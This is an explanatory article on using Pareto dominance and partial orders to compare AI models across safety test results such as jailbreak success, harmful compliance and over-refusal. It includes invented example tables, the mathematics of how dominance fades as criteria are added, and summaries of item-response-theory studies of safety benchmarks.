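# Pareto dominance and partial orders for comparing AI models on safety

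## What it means for one model to be no worse on every criterion

Pareto dominance is a rule for comparing alternatives on several measures without adding the measures together. One alternative dominates another if it is no worse on any measure and better on at least one. For AI safety, the measures are test results, such as how often a model helps with a harmful request or how often an attacker gets past its refusals. Evaluators can use dominance to decide which of two models is safer when the test results don't conflict, but it doesn't rank two models that each do better on a different test. It therefore gives a partial order, meaning a consistent ordering that may leave some pairs unranked.

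The rule is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian economist and engineer. In *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, Emmerich and Deutz (2024) credit him with the concept. Economists call an allocation of goods Pareto efficient when nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Multi-objective optimisation, the study of how to find good designs when the goals conflict, uses the same relation to compare designs. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) mention drug development, where developers must balance potency against side effects and manufacturing cost, and aircraft engine control with eight objectives.

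### Definitions

A criterion is one measured aspect of safety with an agreed better direction. The share of harmful requests that a model complies with is a criterion, and lower is better. A model's safety profile is the list of its scores, one per criterion. Suppose there are $m$ criteria, all of them failure rates, so that lower is better throughout, and write $s_i(A)$ for model A's score on criterion $i$. Its profile is then $s(A) = (s_1(A), \dots, s_m(A))$, and the rest follows from comparing profiles position by position:

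- $A$ weakly dominates $B$, written $A \succeq B$, if $s_i(A) \le s_i(B)$ for every $i$. The two may be equal throughout.
- $A$ dominates $B$, written $A \succ B$, if $A \succeq B$ and $s_j(A) < s_j(B)$ for at least one $j$.
- $A$ and $B$ are incomparable, written $A \parallel B$, if $s_i(A) < s_i(B)$ for some $i$ and $s_j(B) < s_j(A)$ for some other $j$.
- The nondominated set of a group of models, also called the Pareto front, contains every model that no other model in the group dominates.

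Comparing two models criterion by criterion requires that both scores on each criterion come from the same test, run in the same way. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which sets out a method for profiling language models for particular applications, makes this a formal condition. It groups measurements into classes by evaluation context, and comparisons and Pareto sets are meaningful only within a class. If one laboratory allows an attacker a single attempt at a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around a model's refusals) and another allows fifty, their percentages should not be compared.

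Papers use "strict" in different senses. Allmendinger and colleagues note that "strict Pareto dominance" sometimes means the ordinary relation, no worse on any criterion and better on at least one, to distinguish it from weak dominance. Emmerich and Deutz reserve "strictly dominates" for being better on every criterion.

### An invented example with five models

The following five models and their scores are invented. Each score is a failure rate in percent. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests the model carries out. Jailbreak success is the share of jailbreak attacks that work. Knowing falsehood is the share of test questions on which the model asserts something that its other answers show it represents as false. Unauthorised action is the share of tasks in which the model takes a step its instructions did not permit.

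| Model | Harmful compliance | Jailbreak success | Knowing falsehood | Unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 9 | 2 |

Five models make ten pairs.

| Pair | First model better on | Second model better on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | all four | none | A dominates B |
| A, C | jailbreak, action | compliance, falsehood | incomparable |
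| A, D | all four | none | A dominates D |
| A, E | compliance, falsehood, action | jailbreak | incomparable |
| B, C | jailbreak, action | compliance, falsehood | incomparable |
| B, D | all four | none | B dominates D |
| B, E | compliance, falsehood (action tied) | jailbreak | incomparable |
| C, D | compliance, falsehood (others tied) | none | C dominates D |
| C, E | compliance, falsehood | jailbreak, action | incomparable |
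| D, E | compliance, falsehood | jailbreak, action | incomparable |

A dominates B, and three models dominate D. The other six pairs are incomparable, so the nondominated set is A, C and E.

Ties matter only for the pair C and D. C is better on two criteria and level with D on the other two, which is enough for dominance under the usual definition. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) uses a stricter rule to find the nondominated language models in "arenas", where users see two anonymous answers and pick the better one. It excludes a model only if some other model has a strictly higher score on every objective. The paper's reason is that a user who cares about a single objective, on which two models tie, has no performance ground for discarding either. Exact ties can also break the guarantee that the paper's sampling procedure ever stops. Under the strict rule the nondominated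 set here is still A, C and E, because A beats D on all four criteria, but a comparison of C and D alone would keep both. For safety the usual rule seems the better choice, because someone who cares only about tied criteria, such as jailbreaks, loses nothing by choosing C, and everyone else has a reason to prefer it.

### Why the result is an order, and how to draw it

Dominance is transitive. A has lower rates than B on every criterion, and B has lower rates than D, so A must also have lower rates than D, and that pair needs no separate check. No model dominates itself. Together these two properties make dominance a strict partial order and rule out loops in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. They also guarantee, as *Beyond Leaderboards* proves for its own setting, that a finite group of models has at least one nondominated member. We can find one by starting with any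 model and moving to a model that dominates it until no such model exists. These moves can never return to an earlier model, so in a finite group they must stop.

Suppose a sixth model also scored 2, 8, 5, 1. It and A would weakly dominate each other. A partial order does not allow two different things to each be at least as good as the other. An ordering that allows this is called a preorder. Weak dominance is therefore a partial order on profiles but only a preorder on models, a distinction that Emmerich and Deutz draw between the space of scores and the space of things scored. Comparing two models thus has four possible outcomes: one dominates, the other dominates, their profiles are identical, or they are incomparable.

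Incomparable models are different from identical ones, although in both cases neither model ranks above the other. In the example, B and E are incomparable, and so are E and D. If "incomparable" meant "equally safe", B would be as safe as E and E as safe as D, so B would be as safe as D. But B has a lower failure rate than D on all four criteria.

A Hasse diagram, which takes its name from the mathematician Helmut Hasse (1898–1979), shows a partial order at a glance. To draw one, place each model higher than every model it dominates. Then join two models with a line if one dominates the other and no third model lies between them in the order. For the five invented models this gives:

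```
A       C       E
|      /
B     /
 \   /
  \ /
   D
```

One model dominates another exactly when a path leads from the first to the second going only downwards. A dominates D, by way of B, although no line joins them directly; that line would add nothing. No downward path joins B and C, so they are incomparable, and E has no lines at all because it is incomparable with everything. The nondominated models are those with no line going up from them. (In Emmerich and Deutz the better element sits lower on the page, because they treat every problem as one of minimising. Here the safer model is on top.)

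A model's height in a Hasse diagram does not by itself show how it compares with other models. E is in the top row and D is in the bottom row, but there is no path between them, and E could just as well be drawn beside D. *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (2024), a survey of methods built on partially ordered sets, points out that the rows of a Hasse diagram give a first approximation to a ranking with ties. That may be good enough for exploring data, but as a safety ranking it would put E above B and D, which the scores do not support.

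### Agreement under every weighting

The usual way of turning several scores into one is a weighted average, and the usual quarrel is about the weights. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, asked when a comparison of this kind survives every possible choice of weights. Their main application is the Human Development Index, which in its traditional form averages a country's achievements in health, education and standard of living. They proved that a comparison is fully robust exactly when one alternative is at least as good on every dimension. For failure rates, where lower is better, the statement becomes

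$$A \succeq B \iff \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, s_i(A) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, s_i(B) \quad \text{for all weights } w_1, \dots, w_m \ge 0.$$

To prove this, first suppose A's rate is no higher than B's on each criterion. Multiplying both rates by the same non-negative weight keeps A's no higher, and so does adding up the results. For the other direction, suppose A's weighted total is no higher than B's under all weightings. One permitted weighting puts all the weight on criterion $i$, which reduces the inequality to $s_i(A) \le s_i(B)$. Applying this to each criterion gives weak dominance.

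The main reason to take a dominance result seriously is that it holds however people weight the criteria. One person may think that jailbreaks matter ten times as much as falsehoods and another may think the opposite, but they will still agree that A is at least as safe as B, so long as they care only about these four criteria and prefer fewer failures to more. They don't even need to know their own weights. The agreement also doesn't depend on averaging the scores. Someone who judges each model by its single worst score will put A (8) ahead of B (10), and any overall measure that never improves when a failure rate rises will rate A at least as safe as B.

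The theorem also implies that for any incomparable pair, some weights favour one model and some favour the other. With equal weights, A averages 4% and C averages 5%, so A looks safer. With weights of 0.4 each on harmful compliance and knowing falsehood and 0.1 each on the other two criteria, A averages 3.7% and C averages 3.5%, so C looks safer, and neither set of weights is absurd.

An average alone does not show whether one model's lead over another depends on the weights. The equal-weight averages of the five models are 4 for A, 5 for C, 5.25 for B, 5.5 for E and 6.5 for D, which looks like a complete ranking. C leads D by 1.5 points, and A leads E by the same margin. D can never overtake C, whatever the weights, but A loses its lead over E once jailbreak success gets enough weight. Hamel and Kostner (2023), in *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, describe this as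 a loss of information that comes with every ranking function. They say a reader cannot tell from the ranking numbers alone whether one alternative is really better than another or ranks higher only because of the ranking procedure, and they think discussions of ranking methods often neglect this.

Dominance also survives any change of scale that preserves order. Foster and colleagues derive this from the same theorem. Dominance depends only on the order of the scores on each dimension, so applying a separate increasing function to each dimension leaves it unchanged. Rescaling can change a ranking by average, however. Suppose an evaluator reports unauthorised actions per thousand tasks instead of per hundred and leaves the other columns alone. B's four numbers become 3, 10, 6 and 20, with an average of 9.75, and C's become 1, 12, 4 and 30, with an average of 11.75. B is now ahead, where before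 C was, though neither model has changed. The evaluator could adjust the weights to compensate, because a weight's meaning depends on the unit it multiplies. Safety criteria seldom come in a common unit, so it is an advantage that dominance doesn't depend on the choice of units.

### Size of differences and absolute safety

Methods that use only the order of the scores discard the distances between them. The survey of partially ordered sets counts it as a strength that these methods never compute a difference or a ratio between two values, but for safety decisions it is also a weakness. A's rates are lower than B's by 1, 2, 1 and 1 percentage points, and A would still dominate B if each lead were a hundredth of that size. (The example treats the rates as exact. Real rates come from finite tests and carry error, which makes tiny leads even harder to interpret.) A also has lower rates than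 E on three criteria, by 4, 4 and 1 points, while E's jailbreak rate is 3 points lower than A's. If E's jailbreak rate were 7.9%, only a tenth of a point below A's, the two models would remain incomparable, though few people would hesitate to choose A.

The more serious limit is that dominance is relative. If every figure in the table rose by 20 percentage points, all five models would fail far more often, but all ten results would stay the same. Hamel and Kostner say their own ranking method compares alternatives only with each other, not with an outside scale such as temperature, and the same is true of dominance. Every finite group has a nondominated member, even if all the models in it are very unsafe. Whether a model is nondominated also depends on which other models are in the group. If A's developer withdrew it, B would enter the nondominated set without having become any safer.

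A model can even be nondominated because of its score on a single criterion. E has the lowest jailbreak rate of the five, so no other model can be at least as good as E on every criterion, and E would remain nondominated even with a knowing-falsehood rate of 90%. A nondominated model is therefore not necessarily safe or good across all the criteria.

An absolute standard sets a limit that does not depend on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose a regulator required a failure rate of at most 10% on each of the four criteria. A, B and E would pass, even though A dominates B. C and D would fail because both have a jailbreak rate of 12%, even though no model dominates C. If the regulator instead required an unauthorised-action rate of at most 0.5%, all five models would fail, including the nondominated ones. However, if A dominates B and B meets every limit, A meets them too, so a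 regulator who has cleared B on these criteria need not check A against the same limits.

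## Choosing the criteria and which way each one points

Comparing models by dominance requires a list of criteria but no weights, and the result can change completely with the list. A single criterion can prevent one model from dominating another, but only if it is on the list. Choosing the criteria therefore requires a judgement about what matters.

### Adding and duplicating criteria

Suppose an evaluator adds a fifth criterion to the invented example: over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Lower is better.

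| Model | Harmful compliance | Jailbreak success | Knowing falsehood | Unauthorised action | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 5 |

On the first four criteria, A dominated B, and A, B and C each dominated D. Adding over-refusal rate as a criterion removes all four dominance relations. B declines 4% of harmless requests and A declines 9%, so each is now better than the other on at least one criterion. D has the lowest over-refusal rate, so no model dominates it. All ten pairs are now incomparable, so all five models are nondominated.

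To weakly dominate model B on five criteria, model A must weakly dominate it on the first four and be no worse on the fifth. If scores are exact, adding a criterion can therefore remove weak dominance but never create it. The same is true of strict dominance, except that when two models tie on every existing criterion, a new one can put one of them ahead. Two incomparable models stay incomparable when criteria are added, because each still scores better than the other on at least one criterion.

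Adding an exact duplicate of a criterion doesn't change any dominance result, because if A is no worse than B on jailbreak success, it is also no worse on a copy of jailbreak success. *Multiobjective Test Problems with Degenerate Pareto Fronts* (2018) proves more generally that adding an objective that is a non-decreasing function of the existing ones doesn't change the set of nondominated solutions. For example, an evaluator could add the average of the four original failure rates as another criterion without changing any dominance result on those four.

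A weighted average does react to duplicates. Take the original four criteria and add a second jailbreak test that happens to give the same five results as the first. The equal-weight averages become 4.8 for A, 5.4 for E, 6.2 for B, 6.4 for C and 7.6 for D. C falls from second place to fourth and E rises from fourth to second, although nobody has learned anything new about either model. (Real tests never copy each other exactly, and chance differences between two tests of the same behaviour can break a dominance relation.)

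### Criteria without an agreed direction

Most people want models to decline fewer harmless requests, but they disagree about whether over-refusal is a matter of safety or of usefulness. If it affects only usefulness, the four dominance results stand and the evaluator can report over-refusal alongside them. The best argument for making it a criterion is that, without it, a model that declines every request has a failure rate of zero on all four original criteria and so dominates all five models. With over-refusal included, that model fails the new criterion 100% of the time and dominates none of them. A needless refusal can also do harm, for instance when someone asks which symptoms of an overdose need an ambulance.

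Refusal strictness, meaning how readily a model refuses in general, is a worse criterion because it has no agreed direction. If some readers want a stricter model and others a more permissive one, an evaluator who wants a result both groups accept must list strictness twice, once in each direction. Any difference in strictness then makes two models incomparable, because each is better in one direction. It is better to measure harmful compliance and over-refusal separately, as the example does. Both are mistakes, so less of each is better, and a model that tells harmful requests from harmless ones can do well on both.

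For some traits, both too much and too little are bad. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) measures such traits with an "ideal band". One example is a choice between a certain \$10, a 50% chance of \$30 and a 1% chance of \$500. Models that are reckless or too averse to risk do badly on it. The band for this item runs from −3 to 1 on the paper's scale of risk aversion. The paper models the probability of success as the product of two S-shaped curves, one rising at the lower limit and one falling at the upper limit, so that success is most likely in the middle of the band.

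Risk aversion cannot serve as a criterion in its raw form, but the distance outside the band can. If the band is $[l, u]$ and a model's level is $x$, define

$$s(x) = \max(0,\; l - x,\; x - u).$$

Every level inside the band scores 0, and a lower score is always better. With limits of −3 and 1, a model at −4 and a model at 2 both score 1. The disagreement is now about where to set the limits, which vary with the task. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each item its own band. An evaluator who uses one band for everything has to justify that choice.

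Dangerous capability poses a different difficulty. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally draws the usual distinction between what a system can do (capability) and what it tends to do (propensity). Two models might both refuse every request for help with a nerve agent, though only one knows how to synthesize it. Their harmful-compliance scores would be the same, but an attacker who got past the refusals would gain far more from the model with that knowledge. This is a reason to include dangerous knowledge as a criterion, with less counting as better.

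However, the same knowledge has good uses. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that the capability a chemistry tutor needs also makes harm easier. They add that a safety assessment may rate GPT-5 below GPT-2 because GPT-2 cannot produce a weapon design. If dangerous knowledge is one of the criteria, a more capable model will rarely dominate a less capable one, however well it behaves. A comparison of what happens if the safeguards fail should therefore include dangerous capability, while a comparison of how models behave in ordinary use should report it separately.

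### Splitting and merging categories

A category such as harmful compliance combines many kinds of request. Suppose half the requests in the test concern hacking and half concern poisons. A's 2% could be the average of 3.5% on hacking and 0.5% on poisons, and B's 3% the average of 2% and 4%. A dominates B on the original four criteria, but if the evaluator splits this category, the two become incomparable because B is better on hacking. Splitting cannot make incomparable models comparable as long as the merged score gives each part the same weight for every model, because a model that is no worse on each part is then no worse on the average.

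Merging criteria can also restore dominance that an added criterion removed. Suppose the evaluator replaces harmful compliance and over-refusal with a single rate of wrong refusal decisions, from a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. A and E then score 5.5%, and B, C and D all score 3.5%, so B and C dominate D again. But C's mistakes are mostly needless refusals (6%, against 1% harmful compliance), whereas D complies with four times as many harmful requests. By merging the two rates, the evaluator has implicitly given a harmful answer and a needless refusal equal weight.

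HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, shows that a single category can combine different tendencies. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the answers of 81 models to 398 HarmBench items, as recorded on the HELM Safety leaderboard. The items include direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. If all of them measured a single tendency to refuse, one scale should be enough to predict which items a model passes. Three scales, one for each kind of request, predicted held-out answers better in all five random splits of the data (a log-loss of 0.258, against 0.322 for the best single scale; lower is better). Models' positions on the direct and scenario scales correlate at 0.785, but their positions on the copyright scale correlate with the other two at only 0.451 and 0.603.

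One explanation is that reproducing a copyrighted text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training, not on whether it recognises a harmful request. Even without the copyright items, separate scales for direct and scenario requests predicted slightly better than a single scale (0.278 against 0.293, where lower is better). A single HarmBench rate can therefore rank one model above another that refuses more of the direct requests.

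Criteria can be split until every prompt is its own criterion, at which point one lucky answer is enough to prevent dominance. Existing labels don't mark the right places to stop. Yu and colleagues cite work in which prompts under the single label "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct groups, such as operational planning and narrative role-play. A reasonable rule is to split a criterion only where its parts differ in who gets hurt or how badly.

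### How many different things safety benchmarks measure

Item response theory offers a statistical view of which categories belong together. It comes from educational testing, and here it treats each model as an examinee and each prompt as a question. In the common two-parameter version, the probability that model $m$ gives the safe response to item $j$ is

$$P(x_{mj}=1) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\big),$$

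where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The number $\theta_m$ is the model's underlying ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_j$ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates models just above that difficulty from models just below it.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied this to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items and 192 language models. They collected one response per model and item, scored it with the method each benchmark prescribes, and fitted a separate curve model to each benchmark. This gave eight abilities for each of the 134 models with complete valid scores. They ran a factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying quantities that account for the correlations between the eight abilities. Three factors explained 77% of the variance.

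| Factor | Benchmarks | What the benchmarks test |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | refusing harmful requests; answering harmless requests that look harmful |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | truthful answers; refusing harmful requests |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | refusing harmful requests; handling health requests in context |

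A single factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted badly, so the eight benchmarks do not measure one thing called safety. The exact number of factors is less certain. The comparative fit index was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three, where the usual threshold is 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation never reached the level that counts as a close fit. In models fitted directly to the individual items, two factors did best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The paper's robust conclusion is "at least two" factors.

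The most important result for dominance is that models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.77 and −0.67. The invented example has a similar tension, though the pattern isn't perfect. A has low harmful compliance and the highest over-refusal rate. AHB and TruthfulQA are also negatively correlated (−0.56). HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are nearly duplicates, with a correlation of 0.89, so an unweighted average of all eight benchmarks gives extra weight to what those two share, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn.

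The data cannot determine which end of a factor is better. Twenty-five well-chosen items reproduced the full ranking with a rank correlation of 0.96 when OR-Bench-Hard was reversed before being averaged with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, and 0.79 when it was not reversed. The reversed average measures strictness consistently, but it gives credit for refusing harmless requests, so the improvement is not evidence that stricter models are safer.

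*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, is an item response analysis of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test reasoning and ten come from a safety suite. The analysis allows each question to draw on several abilities. It did not use the reasoning and safety categories, but it recovered two dimensions that the researchers identify as safety and general reasoning. Six of the safety benchmarks, including HarmBench and WildJailbreak, correlate with the safety dimension at 0.84 to 0.91 in absolute value.

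Two other tests mostly measure reasoning. BBQ, a test of social bias, correlates with the reasoning dimension at 0.85, and a low score may partly mean that a model misunderstood the question. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and Ai2 counts refusing or failing to supply that knowledge as the good result. WMDP correlates with reasoning at −0.89. If both tests are criteria, a model that reasons well will usually be ahead on BBQ and behind on WMDP, so it will be incomparable with most weaker models regardless of how prone it is to misbehave.

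The two studies can find different numbers of factors without contradicting each other, because the factors depend on which tests are included, as Ai2 says of its own result. Neither set of tests covers a criterion like unauthorised action. Ai2's models are also old, with none released after March 2025. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran 18,000 simulated conditions and found that the estimation tools that scale to large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings and item estimates when the set of models is small or unusually distributed. This caution applies to the whole line of work, because these studies have between 81 and 192 models, while human testing typically has thousands of examinees.

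### Replacing many criteria with a few factors

Since long lists of criteria prevent dominance, it is tempting to compare models on two or three factors instead. Whether this is legitimate depends on the loadings, the numbers that link factors to scores. Write $f_k(A)$ for model A's value on factor $k$, with lower values better, and suppose the factors predict each failure rate by

$$\hat{s}_i(A) = c_i + \sum_{k} \lambda_{ik} f_k(A),$$

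where $\lambda_{ik}$ is the loading of criterion $i$ on factor $k$ and $c_i$ is a constant. If every loading is zero or positive and A is no worse than B on every factor, then each term in A's sum is no larger than the matching term in B's. A therefore weakly dominates B on the predicted scores.

The reverse is false, because a model can dominate on the criteria without dominating on the factors. For example, suppose lower values are better and two criteria depend on two factors through $\hat{s}_1 = 2f_1 + f_2$ and $\hat{s}_2 = f_1 + 2f_2$. A model with factor values 1 and 3 has predicted scores of 5 and 7, and a model with factor values 4 and 2 has predicted scores of 10 and 8. The first model dominates on the criteria, but the two are incomparable on the factors. Both criteria depend on both factors, and the first model's lead of 3 on $f_1$ outweighs its deficit of 1 on $f_2$.

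When all loadings are non-negative, a model that dominates another on the factors also dominates it on the scores those factors predict. The factors can therefore rank more pairs than the real scores do only because they leave out the part of each score they fail to predict. Some of that part is noise, but some may be a harm that only one test detects. In the eight-benchmark study, three factors left 23% of the variance unexplained.

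When some loadings are negative, a model can dominate another on the factors without dominating it on the predicted scores. Refusal strictness has loadings of both signs. Suppose two models are equal on truthfulness and contextual harm, and one is stricter. If stricter counts as better, the stricter model dominates on the factors. But its predicted score is better on HarmBench and worse on OR-Bench-Hard, so the two models are incomparable on the predicted scores. Reversing the factor doesn't help, because the positive loadings become negative.

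The same problem arises in multi-objective optimisation. *Detection of Hidden Objectives and Interactive Objective Reduction* (2022) notes that linear principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, works from correlations and so is not guaranteed to preserve dominance. Estimating the factors can also cause problems. *Paradoxical Results in Multidimensional Item Response Theory* (Hooker, Finkelman and Schwartzman, 2009) investigates cases in which a correct answer lowers an examinee's estimated ability on some dimension. A model could therefore answer every item at least as well as another and still score worse on a factor. Factors are useful for spotting near-duplicates and tests that measure something unintended, but the dominance comparison should use the criteria.

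### Fixing the list in advance

A developer who can choose the criteria after seeing the scores can nearly always avoid being dominated. For example, D's developer could propose adding over-refusal, on which D is best, and D would join the nondominated set. E is in that set only because of its jailbreak rate. A developer can also leave out a criterion so that its model dominates another. Without jailbreak success, A dominates E on the other three original criteria, and A's developer could advertise that.

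Evaluators should fix the list of criteria, the direction of each and the reason for including it before anyone sees the scores. Over-refusal may well belong on the list, but the case for it should not depend on who benefits. Several recommendations from Yu and colleagues would help. The researchers ask benchmark designers to state which risks a test covers and excludes, to define each harm and say whose values inform the judgement, and to keep exact versions of prompts, scoring rules and any model used as a judge. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed specify the risks they cover.

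Even when the list is fixed early, developers can still choose favourable tests, because they know how their earlier models scored on public benchmarks and can guess which ones will suit the next model. It is therefore better if somebody else draws up the list. New hazards may also turn up after the list is fixed, and the rules should allow them to be added. The evaluator can then report the result both on the original list and with the addition.

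The available tests limit even an honest list of criteria. Yu and colleagues classified 170 of the 210 benchmarks (81%) as testing only risks that researchers already understood and had specified. Another 33 test for new forms of known risks, and just two test for entirely unforeseen ones. Adding a criterion can remove dominance, so a gap in coverage makes a dominance result look firmer than it is.

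Poor measurement can also have the opposite effect and prevent dominance for no good reason. Yu and colleagues describe safety scores as proxies of proxies, because a designer first turns an abstract harm into a set of prompts and then turns the answers into a number. Only 79 of the benchmarks base their definitions or proxies on an established framework, regulation or societal standard, and 79% use a pass or failure rate as their main or only measure. Some tests have also become so easy that they no longer separate current models. Stewart and colleagues found average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94 on three of the four refusal datasets in HELM Safety. A tie on such a test does not prevent dominance, but a difference of one or two prompts counts as much as a difference of twenty points.

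The format of the tests also matters. In the same review, 68% of the benchmarks rely on single-turn exchanges. An evaluator who built a list of criteria from those alone would have almost no evidence on unauthorised action, which mostly appears when a model works through a multi-step task.

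## How fast dominance disappears as criteria are added

In the invented example, a single extra criterion removed all four dominance relations. A simple probability model gives an idea of how common such losses are. Take two models at random and compare them on $d$ criteria. Assume that no scores tie, that neither model has an advantage at the outset, and that the criteria are independent, so that a lead on one gives no hint about who leads on the next. Each criterion is then like the toss of a fair coin. Model A is better on all $d$ criteria with probability $2^{-d}$, and so is model B. Both cannot happen at once, so the chance that one of the two dominates the other is

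$$P(\text{dominance}) = 2 \cdot 2^{-d} = 2^{1-d}.$$

Allmendinger and colleagues derive the same expression for multi-objective optimisation. Every added criterion halves the chance. A group of $n$ models has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so on average $n(n-1)\,2^{-d}$ pairs contain a dominant model. (The average is exact even though the pairs overlap, because expectations add up whether or not events are independent.)

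| Criteria | Chance that one of two models dominates | Expected dominating pairs among 20 models (190 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 95 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 11.9 |
| 10 | 0.195% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.00019% | 0.0004 |

With ten criteria, a group of 20 models will probably contain no pair in which one model dominates the other. Allmendinger and colleagues multiply the chances of no dominance in each of the 190 pairs, which gives $(1 - 2^{1-d})^{190}$, or about 69% for $d = 10$.

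The result does not depend on how the scores are spread out. Jailbreak rates might cluster near zero while over-refusal rates range widely, and the chance would still be $2^{1-d}$, because dominance uses only the order of the scores on each criterion. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, use this to replace any independent, continuous scores with numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The formula is a baseline because it assumes independence, which real safety tests usually violate.

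### The size of the nondominated set

Evaluators often want to know how many models remain after they discard the dominated ones. Let $M(n,d)$ be the expected number of nondominated models among $n$ models on $d$ independent criteria. With one criterion and no ties, only the best model is nondominated, so $M(n,1) = 1$.

For more criteria, line the models up from best to worst on the last criterion. Only the $k-1$ models ahead of the one in position $k$ can dominate it, since every model behind it is worse on that last criterion. The models ahead are all better on the last criterion, so one of them dominates it exactly when it is also better on the other $d-1$. The model in position $k$ is therefore nondominated if it belongs to the nondominated set of the first $k$ models on $d-1$ criteria. Each of those $k$ models has the same chance of belonging to that set, namely $M(k,d-1)/k$. Adding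 up the positions gives

$$M(n,d) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{M(k,d-1)}{k}.$$

In *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum among*, Jacobovic and Zuk (2023) state the same recurrence in terms of the probability that a given model is nondominated, $M(n,d)/n$.

For two criteria the sum is the harmonic number $H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n$. With 20 models this comes to 3.6. For three criteria, each term is a harmonic number divided by its position:

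$$M(20,3) = \frac{1}{1} + \frac{1.5}{2} + \frac{1.833}{3} + \dots + \frac{3.598}{20} = 7.3.$$

Repeating the step gives the rest of the second column below. A spreadsheet is enough, since each column of values needs only a running total of the previous one. A closed formula with alternating signs also exists, but Jacobovic and Zuk used the recurrence for their calculations because the alternating sum is numerically unstable.

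| Criteria | Expected nondominated models out of 20 | Large-$n$ approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 14.2 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 19.7 | 0.05 |

The third column comes from the formula that textbooks and papers most often quote,

$$M(n,d) \approx \frac{(\ln n)^{d-1}}{(d-1)!},$$

which is correct in the limit when $d$ stays fixed and $n$ grows. It is a poor guide for the numbers of models that evaluators compare. At ten criteria it puts the expected size of the nondominated set at a twentieth of a model, though every group has at least one nondominated member.

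The approximation fails because it keeps only the largest of several terms. Bai, Devroye and colleagues (2005), in *Maxima in Hypercubes*, give the full expansion. For three criteria it is

$$M(n,3) \approx \frac{(\ln n)^2}{2} + \gamma \ln n + \frac{1}{2}\left(\gamma^2 + \frac{\pi^2}{6}\right),$$

where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. With 20 models the three terms are 4.49, 1.73 and 0.99. They add up to 7.2, close to the exact 7.3, whereas the first alone is far too small. In general the second term is $\gamma(d-1)/\ln n$ times the first. At five criteria, it would take about ten billion models to bring that ratio down to a tenth.

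Jacobovic and Zuk prove that the chance that a given model is nondominated changes sharply around $d = \ln n$, where $d$ is the number of criteria and $n$ is the number of models. As the group grows, the chance goes to zero if the number of criteria grows more slowly than $\ln n$, and to one if it grows faster. For 20 models $\ln n$ is 3.0, and for 100 models it is 4.6. The change is gradual in a group of 20. With independent criteria, a given model has a 36% chance of being nondominated on three criteria, 55% on four and 71% on five, so four criteria are enough to leave more than half the group nondominated on average.

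### How many criteria leave almost nothing dominated

A stricter threshold marks the point where hardly any dominated models remain in the whole group. We can find it roughly by setting the expected number of dominating pairs to one. For large groups $n(n-1)$ is close to $n^2$, and $n^2\,2^{-d} = 1$ when

$$d = 2\log_2 n = \frac{2}{\ln 2}\ln n \approx 2.885 \ln n.$$

The threshold is 8.6 criteria for 20 models and 13.3 for 100. Doubling the number of models raises it by only two criteria, so adding models to a comparison does little to preserve dominance.

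Ilienko and Jin prove that, when the number of criteria exceeds this threshold by $c$ (which may be negative), the number of dominated models approaches a Poisson distribution with mean $2^{-c}$. A Poisson distribution describes how many events occur when each has a small chance. At the threshold, the mean is one and the probability that no model is dominated is $e^{-1}$, or 37%. Each additional criterion halves the mean. This is a limit theorem, but it works fairly well for small groups. For 20 models, the exact recurrence gives an average of 1.14 dominated models at eight criteria and 0.62 at nine.

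Near the threshold, the few remaining dominance relations are also isolated from one another. Ilienko and Jin show that, in the limit, each dominated model has only one model above it. A Hasse diagram would show mostly unconnected points, with perhaps one or two joined pairs and no chain of three models from which to build even a partial ranking.

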